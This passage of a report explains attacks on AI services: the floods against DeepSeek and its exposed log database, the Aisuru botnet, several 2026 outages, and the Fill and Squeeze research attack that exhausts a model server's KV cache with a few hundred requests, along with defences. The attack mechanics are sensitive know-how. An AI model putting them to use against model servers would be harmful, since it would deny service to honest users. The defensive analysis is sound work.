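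The case that attacks contributed to the trouble is stronger for the night of 27 January. Application-layer floods had increased by then, and DeepSeek changed its address in the middle of the night. That would have done little to relieve a surge of customers unless the company was also moving to bigger servers. But the peak XLab recorded, from 03:00 to 04:00 on 28 January, was early afternoon in New York on the day news about DeepSeek wiped nearly $600 billion off the chipmaker Nvidia's market value. Many Americans were presumably trying the chatbot for the first time. Because application-layer floods imitate ordinary users, it is hard to tell from outside how much of the traffic was hostile.

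Antiy believes that growth in users had already pushed DeepSeek's servers close to their limit, and that the floods of traffic then overloaded them. This explanation fits the evidence best, although only DeepSeek's records could show how much each cause contributed.

### American addresses

Some of the Chinese firms also suggested who was responsible or why, though the evidence for these suggestions is weak. An expert at 360 warned of state-level adversaries, and Antiy's chairman, Xiao Xinguang, said the attacks had a clear political background. XLab listed several possible motives, from commercial competition to government-backed sabotage.

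NSFOCUS traced 20% of what it called the attack infrastructure to the United States, 17% to the United Kingdom and 9% to Australia. An attacker in any country could have produced this pattern, because the traffic came through intermediate machines. In a reflection flood, the victim receives traffic from third-party servers, whose locations depend on where people have left such servers open. The application-layer floods came through proxies, and the botnets used devices that belong to unsuspecting households.

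Xiao also saw an American cultural background in RapperBot's code and read "hail china mainland" in HailBot's as an attempt by people hostile to China to frame it. He was right about RapperBot in that an American has since admitted to running it, but its operators rented it to paying customers, so their nationality is weak evidence of who wanted DeepSeek offline. Global Times' *Musk’s X outage linked to same botnet that targeted DeepSeek* reports that XLab also blamed RapperBot for an attack on Elon Musk's social network X in March 2025. Attacks on a Chinese AI company and then an American social network within six weeks look more like the work of a business than a national campaign.

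### The open database

While DeepSeek was dealing with the floods, researchers at Wiz checked which of its systems they could reach from the internet. They found about 30 subdomains (addresses ending in deepseek.com). Most led to harmless things such as the chatbot, the status page and the API's documentation, but two led to a database that required no password. The researchers found it within minutes. Wiz told DeepSeek, which quickly secured the database, and Wiz made the discovery public on 29 January.

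The database ran on ClickHouse, open-source software that companies often use to store and search logs. One table held more than a million log entries, the oldest from 6 January. They included chat histories and API keys in plain text, as well as details of DeepSeek's internal services and the folders on its servers. The number of entries doesn't show how many conversations were exposed, because a single exchange can produce several entries and many entries may contain no chat.

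Wiz found that anyone who connected had full control over the database and could have changed or deleted its contents as well as read them. Depending on how DeepSeek had set up the software, they might also have been able to copy passwords and other files from the server and get further into the company's systems. Wiz did not test this, and for ethical reasons its researchers ran no queries more intrusive than listing what the database contained.

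There is no public evidence that anyone else copied or changed anything, although Golan Yosef, chief security officer at the API security company Pynt, told Communications of the ACM's *AI and Cybersecurity* that anyone from hobbyists to organised groups could have got in. It is also unclear how long the database was open. DeepSeek might have exposed it only in late January, with older entries already inside, or much earlier if it regularly deleted old logs. The company did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

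The absence of evidence is not very reassuring, however, because Wiz found the database within minutes using simple methods, and other people were surely looking at DeepSeek that week. An intruder with full control could also have deleted log entries, perhaps including traces of the visit. Xiao thought attackers might be using the floods as cover for a break-in, but said there was not enough information to judge.

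### Why flood defences would not have helped

None of the measures DeepSeek took against the floods would have secured the database. Filters for reflection attacks discard large, unrequested replies, so they would not have blocked the few small queries needed to read a database. Extra capacity would only have let an intruder copy the data faster. The limit on registrations made no difference because the database did not require an account. Moving the chatbot and the API to new addresses would not have added a password to the database, which was a separate system.

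A cap on traffic would not have helped much either. If each of the million entries took up 1,000 bytes, the table would be one gigabyte. An intruder could copy it in about 13 minutes at 10 megabits per second, the rate in the reflection example. That is far too little traffic to stand out at a company in the middle of a DDoS attack.

The database needed much simpler protection. A password requirement would have stopped anonymous visitors. Yosef recommended keeping sensitive databases on an internal network that outsiders can't reach, and continuously scanning for systems exposed by mistake. DeepSeek could also have removed API keys from its logs before storing them, so that a leak of the logs would not have exposed the keys.

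Securing the database blocked further access, but any key already copied would have kept working until its issuer cancelled it. Wiz did not say whose keys it had found, and DeepSeek has not said whether it replaced them.

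## The Aisuru botnet, defences against large floods, and two outages of 2026

Aisuru, a botnet made mostly of hacked home routers, cameras and video recorders, launched the largest DDoS attacks on record in late 2025. Like RapperBot, it descends from Mirai. Nobody has published evidence that it attacked an AI company, but it matters to such companies because anyone could rent part of it and because some of them depend on the protection networks that have to withstand such floods. OpenAI, for example, receives part of its traffic through Cloudflare, which absorbed the largest of these attacks.

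KrebsOnSecurity (2025) describes two ways Aisuru grew. In April 2025, its operators allegedly broke into the software update server of Totolink, a maker of cheap routers, and used it to spread their malware. After the US took over RapperBot that August, Aisuru and rival botnets divided up RapperBot's devices. Roland Dobbins, an engineer at NETSCOUT, said that even after someone cleans an infected device, another botnet usually infects it within minutes.

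### How many devices

The highest estimate of Aisuru's size is more than ten times the lowest. XLab reported around 300,000 devices in September 2025. Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet* (2025) gives about 500,000, while Yoachimik and Pacheco (2025), in *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report*, estimate 1 to 4 million. Neither Cloudflare publication explains how the company made its estimate. Part of the difference may come from counting addresses instead of devices. In Cloudflare's early analysis, 74% of the attacking addresses were active for two days or less, so a count over several weeks could include the same device many times.

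The size of the attacks provides a rough check on estimates of the number of devices in the botnet. RapperBot's devices sent about 20 to 50 megabits per second each. At that rate, Aisuru would have needed between 600,000 and 1.5 million devices for its flood of 29.7 terabits per second. With only 300,000, each would have had to send 99 megabits per second, more than many home connections can upload. But Cloudflare also found hacked cloud servers in the botnet, which have much faster connections, so the lower estimates remain possible.

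Distributors rented out "chunks" of Aisuru for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars, according to Yoachimik and Pacheco. Dobbins said the operators also sold access to the devices as residential proxies, which make a customer's traffic appear to come from an ordinary household. Customers used these proxies for application-layer floods. The proxies may be a greater threat to AI services than the record-breaking floods, because it is hard to block a household's address without also blocking the people who live there.

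### 29.7 terabits per second

The flood of 29.7 terabits per second lasted 69 seconds, according to The Hacker News (2025), and Cloudflare did not name the target. It was large enough to fill 297 links of 100 gigabits per second each. If the whole flood reached a data centre with only one such link, and the link discarded packets at random, fewer than one in 297 packets would get through, whether they came from customers or the attacker.

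Cloudflare's dates for this attack conflict. *Aisuru botnet* places it on both 6 October and 31 October, while Yoachimik and Pacheco include it in a quarter that ended on 30 September. KrebsOnSecurity reported a flood of 29.6 terabits per second on 6 October, which lasted a few seconds and hit a server built to measure such attacks. It is unclear whether this was the same attack, but the report gives some independent support for the size.

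Aisuru used a method called carpet bombing. Its devices sent UDP packets straight to the target, without amplification, and spread them over an average of 15,000 ports per second. A port is a number that identifies which program on the receiving machine a packet is for. The devices also randomised other packet details so that a filter could not pick out the flood by a shared feature. Attacks typically reached full strength almost at once and stopped after 30 to 70 seconds.

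Cloudflare recorded a still larger flood in November 2025, which peaked at 31.4 terabits per second and lasted 35 seconds, The Hacker News (2026) reported. The same botnet, described in the article as a combination of Aisuru and a related network named Kimwolf, started another campaign on 19 December. Its application-layer floods reached 205 million requests per second, compared with a supposed 10,000 for the tool that Anonymous Sudan advertised two years earlier.

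These floods also harmed people who were not targets. During one attack, Global Secure Layer, an Australian internet provider, saw 500 gigabits per second coming from Comcast's network alone. Its engineer Steven Ferguson said such volumes slow the connections of other customers in the area, although Comcast said it was handling the traffic. After weeks of congestion, one victim's network supplier dropped it as a customer. The victim was a protection service for Minecraft servers.

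### After the police action

On 19 March 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against the botnets Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad. According to the US Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026), the four had together infected more than three million devices, and Aisuru alone had issued more than 200,000 attack commands. US investigators seized internet domains and servers that the operators used to control the devices.

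Cloudflare's counts for 2026 do not show a simple fall afterwards.

| Quarter of 2026 | Attacks above 1 terabit per second |
|---|---|
| January to March | 130 |
| April to June | 805 |
| July to September | 251 |

In its report on the third quarter, Cloudflare (2026) calls the drop in very large attacks from 805 to 251 "possibly a reflection" of the police action. The timing makes this doubtful, because the action came at the end of the first quarter and the number of these attacks then rose sixfold before it fell. Even then, it was still nearly twice as high as at the start of the year. The action may have had a delayed effect, or it may have stopped four botnets while others took over their devices, as happened after RapperBot. Cloudflare names two newer botnets, Dysphoria and Evooo1Bot.

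Very large attacks are rare. In the third quarter, Cloudflare blocked 18.2 million network-layer attacks, which flood a target with packets rather than web requests. That was about three times as many as a year earlier. Of the 18.2 million, 98% stayed below 1 gigabit per second, 96% ended within ten minutes, and only about one in 72,500 exceeded 1 terabit per second.

Small attacks can also do damage. In its report on the first half of the year, Cloudflare (2026) estimates that 100 megabits per second can overwhelm a server or website, and that 100 gigabits per second can take most unprotected data centres offline. A university department that runs a model on one rented server therefore has much more reason to worry about ordinary attacks than about one on the scale of Aisuru's.

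All these numbers describe attacks on networks that Cloudflare protects. The company says it handles more than 20% of the web, which is a large but non-random sample. If attackers moved to other targets, Cloudflare's count would fall even if the total number of attacks did not. Cloudflare also decides where one attack ends and the next begins, which affects attack counts more than traffic measurements. And because it sells protection, it benefits when the threat looks large.

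### The 347% figure

Yoachimik and Pacheco of Cloudflare wrote that in September 2025 they saw month-on-month "spikes as high as 347%" in application-layer attack traffic against a sample of leading generative AI services, a figure that others have often repeated. The Hacker News shortened this to a 347% rise in attack traffic against AI companies, without mentioning the sample or the words "as high as".

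An increase of 347% means that traffic reached about four and a half times its earlier level, but Cloudflare did not say what that level was. A rise from one million hostile requests in August to about 4.5 million in September would barely affect a large service, while a rise from ten billion to about 45 billion would be a serious problem. Cloudflare also did not say how many companies were in the sample. "As high as" suggests that 347% was the largest of several increases, and it could come from one attacker who targeted one company for a few days.

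Cloudflare suggests a cause by placing the figure next to two events of September 2025. The Tony Blair Institute published a poll in which Britons saw AI more as an economic risk than as an opportunity, and the Law Commission, which reviews the law in England and Wales, started a review of the use of AI in government. Cloudflare gives no evidence connecting either event to the attacks, such as a message from an attacker or a concentration of British targets. A motive such as extortion would fit the figure equally well.

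The rise in traffic against AI companies probably reflects a real change, because the total number of application-layer attacks that Cloudflare blocked fell by 41% that quarter. The comparison is loose, since the total counts attacks over three months and the figure for AI companies measures traffic in one month. Cloudflare's 2026 reports give no matching figure for AI companies, so it is unclear whether the increase lasted.

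### How a service absorbs a flood

Suppose someone rents all of Aisuru and aims it at the API that the travel agency uses, which sits behind a protection company's network.

The protection company first divides the traffic, using a technique called anycast. It announces the same internet address from all its sites, and routers carry each packet to a nearby site, so a flood from hacked cameras in São Paulo and Texas is split between sites in Brazil and the United States. Cloudflare's data centres in 113 countries shared the flood of 29.7 terabits per second, an average of 263 gigabits per second in each country. The real shares were surely uneven, because infected devices are concentrated in some countries. In one Aisuru attack that Ferguson logged, 11 of the 20 networks that sent the most traffic were American.

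This works only if the network has far more capacity than the attacker. Cloudflare reports a capacity of 500 terabits per second, about 17 times the size of that flood. Very few AI companies could build a similar network just for their own protection. Robert Coelho, who has long worked on defences for game servers, told KrebsOnSecurity that the necessary capacity costs at least $1 million a month.

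At each site, machines then discard packets that no customer would send. Some are malformed, and others are marked as part of a connection that nobody opened. The rest of a carpet-bombing flood may be correctly formed but goes to ports the API doesn't use. Cloudflare advises operators to list the kinds of traffic they expect and drop everything else. Randomising the packets doesn't defeat such a rule, because the rule doesn't depend on what the attack looks like. Lists of hostile addresses are less reliable, since many of Aisuru's addresses disappeared within days.

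All of this has to happen automatically, because the flood of 31.4 terabits per second would have ended before an engineer could read an alert about it.

An application-layer flood gets through these filters because its requests are complete and go to the right port. On a website, the protection company can test whether a request comes from a real browser. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, explains that a machine-learning model gives every request a bot score, which estimates whether a program sent it, and that customers decide which bots to let in. A site can block suspicious visitors or send them a challenge, a short script that the browser must run before it gets the page. Ordinary browsers usually run it in the background within seconds, but a simple attack program can't. An attacker can use a program to control real browsers, but each browser needs much more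 memory and processing time, so the same hardware produces a smaller flood.

Cloudflare recognises many attackers without a challenge. In the third quarter of 2025, nearly 70% of the application-layer attacks it blocked came from botnets it had already seen attacking other customers. About 20% used fake or automated browsers or had other suspicious features.

Rate limits deal with some of what remains. A site might allow each address 100 page loads a minute, which few people would reach. Since a botnet can stay under any limit per address, limits work better on accounts, which take some effort to create.

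### Why an API cannot challenge its callers

The travel agency's program has no browser. If the provider sent it a challenge, it would receive a web page containing a script instead of the summary it expected, and it would stop with an error. The attacker's programs would fail in the same way, but so would every paying customer's. A bot score wouldn't help either, because all the legitimate callers are also bots.

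An API therefore has to tell customers from attackers by their keys, and it has to check the key before doing any heavy computation. Suppose an attacker sends 10,000 requests per second with invented keys, and the gateway needs a thousandth of a second of processor time to reject each one. Rejecting them all would keep ten processor cores busy, which is a minor load. If the gateway instead passed the requests to the models and checked the keys only at billing, 40,000 requests would be occupying GPUs at any moment. This assumes four seconds per request, the median for single requests on the platform that Zheng and colleagues studied.

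The gateway's other checks, such as those on a request's size and the customer's budget, should also run before the request reaches the model. The key check must use few resources. If the gateway looks up every key in a central database, a flood of invented keys can overload the database, and then nobody's key works. Some companies that issue keys build in a check digit, like the last digit of a credit card number, so the gateway can reject most invented keys by arithmetic, without a lookup.

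None of these defences stops an attacker who has a working key, whether it is stolen or comes from a free account. Against such an attacker, the provider has to limit how much computation each user can consume.

The chatbot's website is easier to protect than the API because people visit it in browsers, which can complete a challenge. But its operators then depend on the challenge system. When part of Cloudflare's network failed in November 2025, its challenge product, Turnstile, stopped loading. Cloudflare uses Turnstile on the login page of its own control panel, so most of its customers could not log in to change their settings.

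### A fault that looked like Aisuru

That failure, on 18 November 2025, also shows how easily an operator can mistake a fault for an attack. Cloudflare's network began returning errors for websites around the world, and Moneylife's *Cloudflare CEO Says Global Internet Meltdown Triggered by Faulty Database Update* (2025) lists ChatGPT among the services affected. Cloudflare's engineers first suspected a very large DDoS attack and wondered in their internal chat whether Aisuru was back.

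They had good reasons to suspect an attack. The network kept recovering for a while and then failing again, which internal errors rarely cause. Cloudflare's status page, which runs entirely on other companies' machines, went down at about the same time, so it looked as if someone was attacking both.

A change to a database's permissions caused the outage. The database began producing an oversized file for the bot-scoring system, and the software that read the file crashed. Cloudflare was introducing the change in stages, and the database made a new file every five minutes. The file was bad only when the part of the database that had already changed produced it, so the network alternated between receiving good and bad files. The status page also failed, but this was a coincidence.

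Customers saw the first errors at 11:28 UTC. Cloudflare is one of the world's largest DDoS protection companies and its engineers had full access to its traffic records, but they were not confident of the cause until 13:37.

For customers who still used an older version of Cloudflare's software, the fault gave every request a bot score of zero, the score of an obvious bot. Sites that blocked bots therefore turned away real visitors.

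### The outage of 23 July 2026

Eight months later, DDoS protection blocked legitimate traffic at OpenAI. The main source is the company's own account, in which it does not name the infrastructure provider involved.

According to OpenAI (2026), the outage began at 7:44 a.m. Pacific time with routine network maintenance. The provider's maintenance system mistakenly included extra devices, some of which carried traffic into and out of its regions (groups of data centres). The system removed network routes, and requests between OpenAI's services and the systems they depend on began to fail. Some users of ChatGPT, the API and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, got errors or slow answers. At about 8:49, OpenAI's engineers began moving traffic away from the affected region, and the provider reversed the maintenance change. The services had largely recovered by 11:16.

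Then the provider's automatic DDoS protection switched on in other regions and began to drop OpenAI's traffic. Engineers from the two companies had to lift the protection from critical systems and raise network limits. OpenAI says full recovery came at 2:26 p.m., more than three hours after the initial recovery.

OpenAI does not explain why the protection switched on, but the recovery probably looked like a flood. Engineers had just sent a great deal of traffic to regions that did not normally carry it, and programs whose requests had failed were presumably retrying around the same time. An automatic system that detects sudden jumps in traffic would have registered several at once. Cloudflare had a milder version of this problem during its November outage, when a backlog of login attempts overloaded its control panel just after engineers had fixed the original fault.

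Operators have to keep automatic protection on, because a person would be too slow to stop a flood that lasts 35 seconds, but they can make it more selective. OpenAI says it is working with the provider on more targeted protection and on clearer warnings when traffic approaches a limit. It also plans to rehearse recovery from the loss of a region, including cases where protection blocks traffic on a large scale.

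During the outage, outsiders could learn very little of this. BTW Media reported that at 10:23 a.m. Pacific time, OpenAI had not disclosed the provider, the cause, the location or the share of requests failing. It had said only that it was working on a fix with an infrastructure provider.

### Three chatbots on one morning

On Thursday 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all had problems within a few hours of each other. The times in the table come from the companies' status updates and from press reports, mainly Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*.

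| Service | Problems began (UTC) | Problems ended (UTC) | The company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | About 13:23 | 16:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 13:30 | About 17:07 | An outage at a data centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex | About 14:43 | 16:55 | A routing error, followed by a further period of errors |

None of the three companies mentioned an attack. Some reports counted Google's Gemini as a fourth failure because users had complained about it. But Google announced no incident, and CircleID found none in Google's published service history.

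Claude's and Grok's problems could plausibly have shared a cause, as they began within about seven minutes of each other and Anthropic, which makes Claude, rents computing capacity from Grok's developer, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). ITPro reported that the contract covers all of Colossus 1, one of SpaceXAI's data centres, and SpaceXAI apologised for the Memphis outage to its "impacted compute partners". However, Anthropic also uses Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres, and Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* noted that Anthropic had not said whether its fault was related.

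The link to ChatGPT is much weaker. OpenAI's problems started more than an hour later, and a routing error sounds like a separate fault. Some people on X suggested that users of Claude and Grok had moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. That could have made matters worse, but OpenAI did not mention it in its explanation. The public status pages of Amazon, Microsoft and Cloudflare showed no large failure that could have affected all three services.

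Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* reports that over 90 days, ChatGPT was unavailable 0.36% of the time and Claude's website 0.6%. If the failures were independent, both would be down together 0.36% × 0.6% = 0.00216% of the time, or about 11 minutes a year. On 3 September they were down together for roughly an hour and a half. If every chance overlap lasted that long, one would happen only about every eight years.

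This makes coincidence look less likely than it is. Outages are more common during working hours, when engineers tend to change systems and demand is high. There are also many pairs of large online services, and people notice only the pairs that fail together. The calculation is a reason to look for a link, but it doesn't show that there was one.

### What outsiders can infer from an outage

An outage's symptoms are weak evidence of its cause, even when they seem specific. For instance, an incompatible configuration update has left OpenAI's users unable to log in. During another fault, on 2 June 2026, OpenAI wrongly sent Codex users 429 errors, which mean "too many requests" (OpenAI, 2026).

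Overload does not prove there was an attack either. In another incident, OpenAI changed its own routing and accidentally sent far too much traffic to a small part of its capacity. Users could not load ChatGPT or sign in for about 40 minutes. The servers were overloaded much as they would be in a flood attack, although every request came from a real user.

Sites that collect complaints, such as Downdetector, show quickly that many people have a problem. On the morning of 3 September, Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, used Downdetector to report correctly that all three chatbots were down. Complaints are less reliable for identifying which company is at fault, because people who can't reach a chatbot may blame it for a fault at their internet provider. The complaints about Gemini may have had a similar cause.

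Outsiders can sometimes observe an attack directly, as XLab did in DeepSeek's case. A public map of a supplier's network showed the congestion from Aisuru's attacks on Minecraft servers. Such evidence can't establish that a flood caused an outage, because the defences may have worked while something else failed. Outsiders may see no trace of an application-layer flood, so a lack of evidence doesn't rule one out.

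The operator's explanation is usually the best evidence available, even though the operator has an interest in how the outage is explained. An attack can be less embarrassing than a mistake, so a company that admits its own error is more believable than one that blames unnamed attackers. Detail also helps, because other specialists can check it for consistency. Cloudflare published the faulty database query and a timeline of its engineers' wrong guesses, while Anthropic's two-word explanation for 3 September gives specialists almost nothing to check.

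## An experiment that overloads a model server with few requests

In February 2026, Wang, Fan and colleagues at Zhejiang University in China published *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, which describes an attack that slows a model server for all its users without a flood of traffic. The attack, called Fill and Squeeze, uses up the memory in which the server keeps its conversations. The researchers sent 73 to 555 attack requests per test run to their own server. On one of the three models in the main test, other users then waited more than a minute and a half on average for the first word of an answer.

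### The memory behind a conversation

Each token that a language model writes depends on all the earlier ones. In every layer, the model computes two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value, which it uses when it refers back to that token. Recomputing these lists at every step would be very slow, so the server keeps them in the GPU's memory, in a store called the KV cache. The cache grows with every token of the prompt and the answer, and the server normally frees a request's share only when the request finishes.

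The number of bytes needed for one token is:

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The 2 is for the key and the value. A head is one of several copies of the look-back mechanism working side by side in a layer. The head dimension is the length of the list each head stores.

One of the models in the experiment was Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters. The configuration file that Qwen published with it gives 36 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2 bytes per number:

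2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 147,456 bytes

Each token therefore takes up about 147 kilobytes, although the text of a typical English token is only about four bytes long.

Suppose an operator runs this model on an 80-gigabyte GPU and lets the server software use 90% of the memory, as Wang and colleagues did on their smaller cards. The model's weights take up about 16.4 of those 72 gigabytes, which leaves 55.6 gigabytes for the KV cache, enough for about 377,000 tokens. The real number is slightly lower because the software also needs working memory.

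The model accepts conversations of up to 40,960 tokens, and one of that length takes up 6 gigabytes. The card can hold nine conversations of that length but not ten, or about 377 conversations of 1,000 tokens each.

Qwen3-8B has 32 heads that look back at earlier tokens, and it already saves memory by having each group of four share one set of keys and values. Without this sharing, only two full-length conversations would fit.

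### What happens when the memory is full

In the version of vLLM that the researchers attacked, the scheduler admits requests in order of arrival by default. If the request at the front of the queue needs more memory than is free, the scheduler stops there and does not check whether a smaller one further back would fit. Because of this problem, which engineers call head-of-line blocking, the travel agency's short email could wait behind somebody else's 30,000-token document even when there is enough free memory for the email.

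Meanwhile, the running requests keep growing. When they run out of space, the scheduler evicts one and recomputes it once there is enough space again, as vLLM's *Optimization and Tuning* explains. According to Wang and colleagues, it usually evicts the request it admitted last and deletes its KV cache. To resume that request, the server has to reprocess the prompt and everything it had written so far. The user sees the answer stop partway and continue later.

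Evicting a long conversation wastes more work than evicting a short one. In the worst case, recomputation time grows with the square of the conversation's length, so a conversation twice as long takes four times as long to restore. During this time, the GPU has less time for other users' answers.

Ordinary use can also fill the memory. In *Tiered KV Cache Offloading in vLLM*, Ozeri, Harnik and colleagues (2026) ran long, multi-turn conversations on two GPUs. The memory could hold the history of about 64 conversations. As the number rose from 64 to 128, the server completed far less work because it kept deleting histories that it needed for the next turn.

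Fill and Squeeze creates these conditions on purpose. In the "fill" phase, the attacker's requests occupy memory until new requests have to wait. In the "squeeze" phase, smaller requests keep the memory at its limit, so the server repeatedly evicts and recomputes other users' conversations. Small requests are enough because, when the memory is almost full, a few more tokens can force out a conversation thousands of tokens long.

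### The test and its results

Wang and colleagues used a machine with eight Nvidia L40S GPUs, each with 48 gigabytes of memory, and ran the main tests on one GPU at a time. Each GPU can hold about four full-length Qwen3-8B conversations. The server ran vLLM 0.11.2 with its default scheduling. The simulated honest users sent short instructions at random intervals.

The researchers compared their Fill and Squeeze attack with three earlier ones, Engorgio, LoopLLM and ExtendAttack, which all make a model write far more than it needs to. They sent the earlier attacks at fixed intervals, whereas Fill and Squeeze adjusted to an estimate of how full the server's memory was. They tested Fill and Squeeze with ordinary-looking plain-text requests and with requests taken from ExtendAttack. The table gives the average time that honest users waited for the first word, with the attacker's cost in brackets.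 All figures are averages over five runs.

| Attack | Qwen3-8B | Gemma3-12B-it | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 s | 0.13 s | 0.08 s |
| Engorgio | 0.12 s ($1.18) | 0.13 s ($0.83) | 0.10 s ($1.17) |
| LoopLLM | 1.80 s ($0.80) | 3.46 s ($0.71) | 1.07 s ($1.06) |
| ExtendAttack | 0.85 s ($0.92) | 10.55 s ($0.68) | 13.29 s ($0.85) |
| Fill and Squeeze, plain text | 11.05 s ($0.75) | 97.83 s ($0.67) | 5.31 s ($0.95) |
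| Fill and Squeeze with ExtendAttack | 35.95 s ($0.42) | 104.50 s ($0.46) | 16.08 s ($0.86) |

The dollar figures are estimates of what the attacker's tokens would cost at commercial API prices, since the researchers attacked their own machine. Operators often charge much less for models this small, so a real attack on one might be even cheaper.

The attack also slowed answers once they had started. On Qwen3-8B, the plain-text version raised the average time per token from 35 to 194 milliseconds. A 60-token summary for the travel agency would take about 12 seconds to write instead of 2, on top of the wait for the first word.

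Waits were spread much less evenly on Qwen3-8B than on Gemma, which the averages don't show. On Qwen3-8B, the slowest 1% of honest requests waited at least 400 seconds under the plain-text attack. These requests alone account for at least 4 of the 11 seconds in the average, so most users must have waited much less than the average. On Gemma, the slowest 1% waited at least 168 seconds, less than twice the average, so long waits were much more common.

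In another test, honest users had long conversations instead of sending short instructions. The average wait on Qwen3-8B under attack was 2.57 seconds, but each token took even longer to write than with short instructions. With traffic modelled on records of real use, the attack cost up to 40% less at busy times, because honest users had already filled part of the memory.

### Why longer answers alone did less harm

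The researchers attribute the weak results of earlier attacks to continuous batching, which refills the batch after every step. Older systems waited for the whole batch to finish, so one endless answer delayed every other request in it. With continuous batching and room for 16 requests, an endless answer occupies one place while other requests pass through the remaining 15. Wang and colleagues estimate that each such request delays others by less than about 6 milliseconds, however long its answer gets, if there is enough memory.

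Engorgio's results fit this explanation. The attack sent 4,613 requests to Qwen3-8B without causing any evictions, and honest users waited no longer than usual for the first word.

The other two attacks fit less well with the paper's conclusion that earlier attacks have only a "minor performance impact" on modern servers. ExtendAttack made users of the DeepSeek model wait 13 seconds, more than twice as long as the plain-text version of Fill and Squeeze did, and caused hundreds of evictions. Enough long answers can evidently fill the memory by themselves.

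Fill and Squeeze had an even smaller advantage on SGLang, another popular inference server. SGLang reserves memory for up to 4,096 future tokens when it admits a request, so it can turn requests away while part of its memory is still empty. With Gemma on SGLang, LoopLLM caused an average wait of 267 seconds, compared with 212 for Fill and Squeeze.

An earlier paper, *ThinkTrap* by Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), reported much more damage from long answers. It found that ten requests per minute could cut a server's output to as little as 1% of normal. One of its tests ran a small model on four old gaming GPUs with Transformers, a general-purpose library. Memory use on the busiest card rose from at most 4 gigabytes to 8 after 80 attack requests, and then many requests failed. Lack of memory seems to have caused the failures there too, so the two papers disagree less than it might appear.

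### From a test server to a commercial service

None of these papers documents such an attack on a commercial service. Wang and colleagues attacked only their own machines. Li and colleagues sent a limited number of requests to commercial models, including ChatGPT and Gemini, to see how long the answers would get, but ran their overload tests on private and university servers. They reported the problem to the model providers in October 2025. Their abstract mentions commercial services close to the fall to 1%, so readers could think they slowed a commercial service that much.

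It is uncertain how well Fill and Squeeze would work against a large provider. The attacker has to judge from outside how full the memory is. In the laboratory, the researchers' estimates were in the right range 87% of the time. They also worked with an industry partner to observe a commercial deployment without attacking it. Accuracy there was 77% for one server and 68% when a gateway split traffic between two. An attacker might still get a usable estimate, but would have to prepare on a similar model and GPU.

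The deployment also never used more than 63% of its memory while the researchers were watching, so an attacker would have had to fill more than a third of the memory to reach the limit. Each server used eight GPUs, and in the laboratory, spreading a model over that many left so much room for the KV cache that an attack of the same strength no longer worked. The commercial servers may not behave exactly the same way, because their model was about 30 times the size of Qwen3-8B and its weights took up far more memory.

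A small organisation that runs an open model on one GPU with default settings is much closer to the experiment's conditions. An attacker would still need an account, a stolen key or a server that requires neither.

### Limits and what they cost honest users

Counting requests or filtering network traffic does little against a few hundred valid requests, and the harmful ones are also hard to recognise. The plain-text requests in Fill and Squeeze read like ordinary instructions, so filters that look for gibberish let them through. Li and colleagues tried a detector that stops repetitive answers, but the server still collapsed after dozens of attack requests. In *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe another attack that evaded the tested detectors more than 98% of the time. They favour hard limits on computation, which work without identifying the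 attacker.

The simplest limit is a cap on the number of tokens in an answer, so that no request can occupy memory indefinitely. The software has to enforce the cap, because a model may not follow an instruction to be brief. A low cap cuts off honest users who need a long report or a difficult proof. On Li's old GPUs, a cap of 1,024 tokens made almost no difference to the attack, and even with a cap of 256 the server slowed down considerably. Only a cap of 128 tokens, roughly 100 words, kept it stable. A modern server could probably allow much longer answers, but the right cap depends on its memory and how many people use it at once. A cap on answers also doesn't limit long prompts, which fill the KV cache too.

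Memory quotas cover both prompts and answers. If each customer could use at most a quarter of the cache on the 80-gigabyte card, nobody could hold more than two full-length Qwen3-8B conversations at a time. A law firm analysing three long contracts would have to wait to start the third, even if the rest of the cache was empty. An attacker could get around the quota by opening several accounts. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend applying it to the person or company behind the accounts, but that requires identity or payment checks, which inconvenience honest new customers.

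Quotas can also fail when the operator promises users more than the servers can deliver. *Cooldown Landmines* (2026) tested this on a LiteLLM gateway with simulated model servers. Each user could send 15 requests per minute, but the main servers could accept only 12 between them. After one user sent 14 requests, the gateway sent another user's request to Europe instead of the United States. To prevent this, the operator would have to lower everyone's limit until the limits added up to no more than the servers' capacity, and much of that capacity would then go unused when demand was low.

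Admission control means deciding whether to accept a request before starting work on it. A server can refuse new requests when memory is short, which protects requests already running but turns away honest users. Gu and colleagues describe a test of this trade-off in a different setting, where small devices pass difficult inputs to a larger model. An overall limit on requests from unknown users cut the 99th-percentile delay for honest requests from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds, but the system then rejected 52.1% of honest requests from unknown users, up from 2.8%.

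A less strict form of admission control lets small requests go ahead of a large one that does not fit. The travel agency's email would then not have to wait behind the long document. But if small requests keep arriving, the document may never get enough room, and an attacker could send them deliberately.

Fair scheduling changes the order in which the server accepts requests. *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (2024) proposes keeping a running total of the service each customer has received and giving priority to the customer with the lowest total. If an attacker has used 50,000 tokens and the travel agency 500, the agency goes first. When a customer returns after a break, the scheduler raises their total so that they cannot claim all their unused service at once.

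Li and colleagues tested a scheduler based on this method that also paused each request after 1,024 tokens and sent it to the back of the queue. The server survived an attack by a single user, but several attackers working together could still clog the queue. Honest users with long tasks, such as mathematical problems, got slower service because the scheduler kept interrupting their requests.

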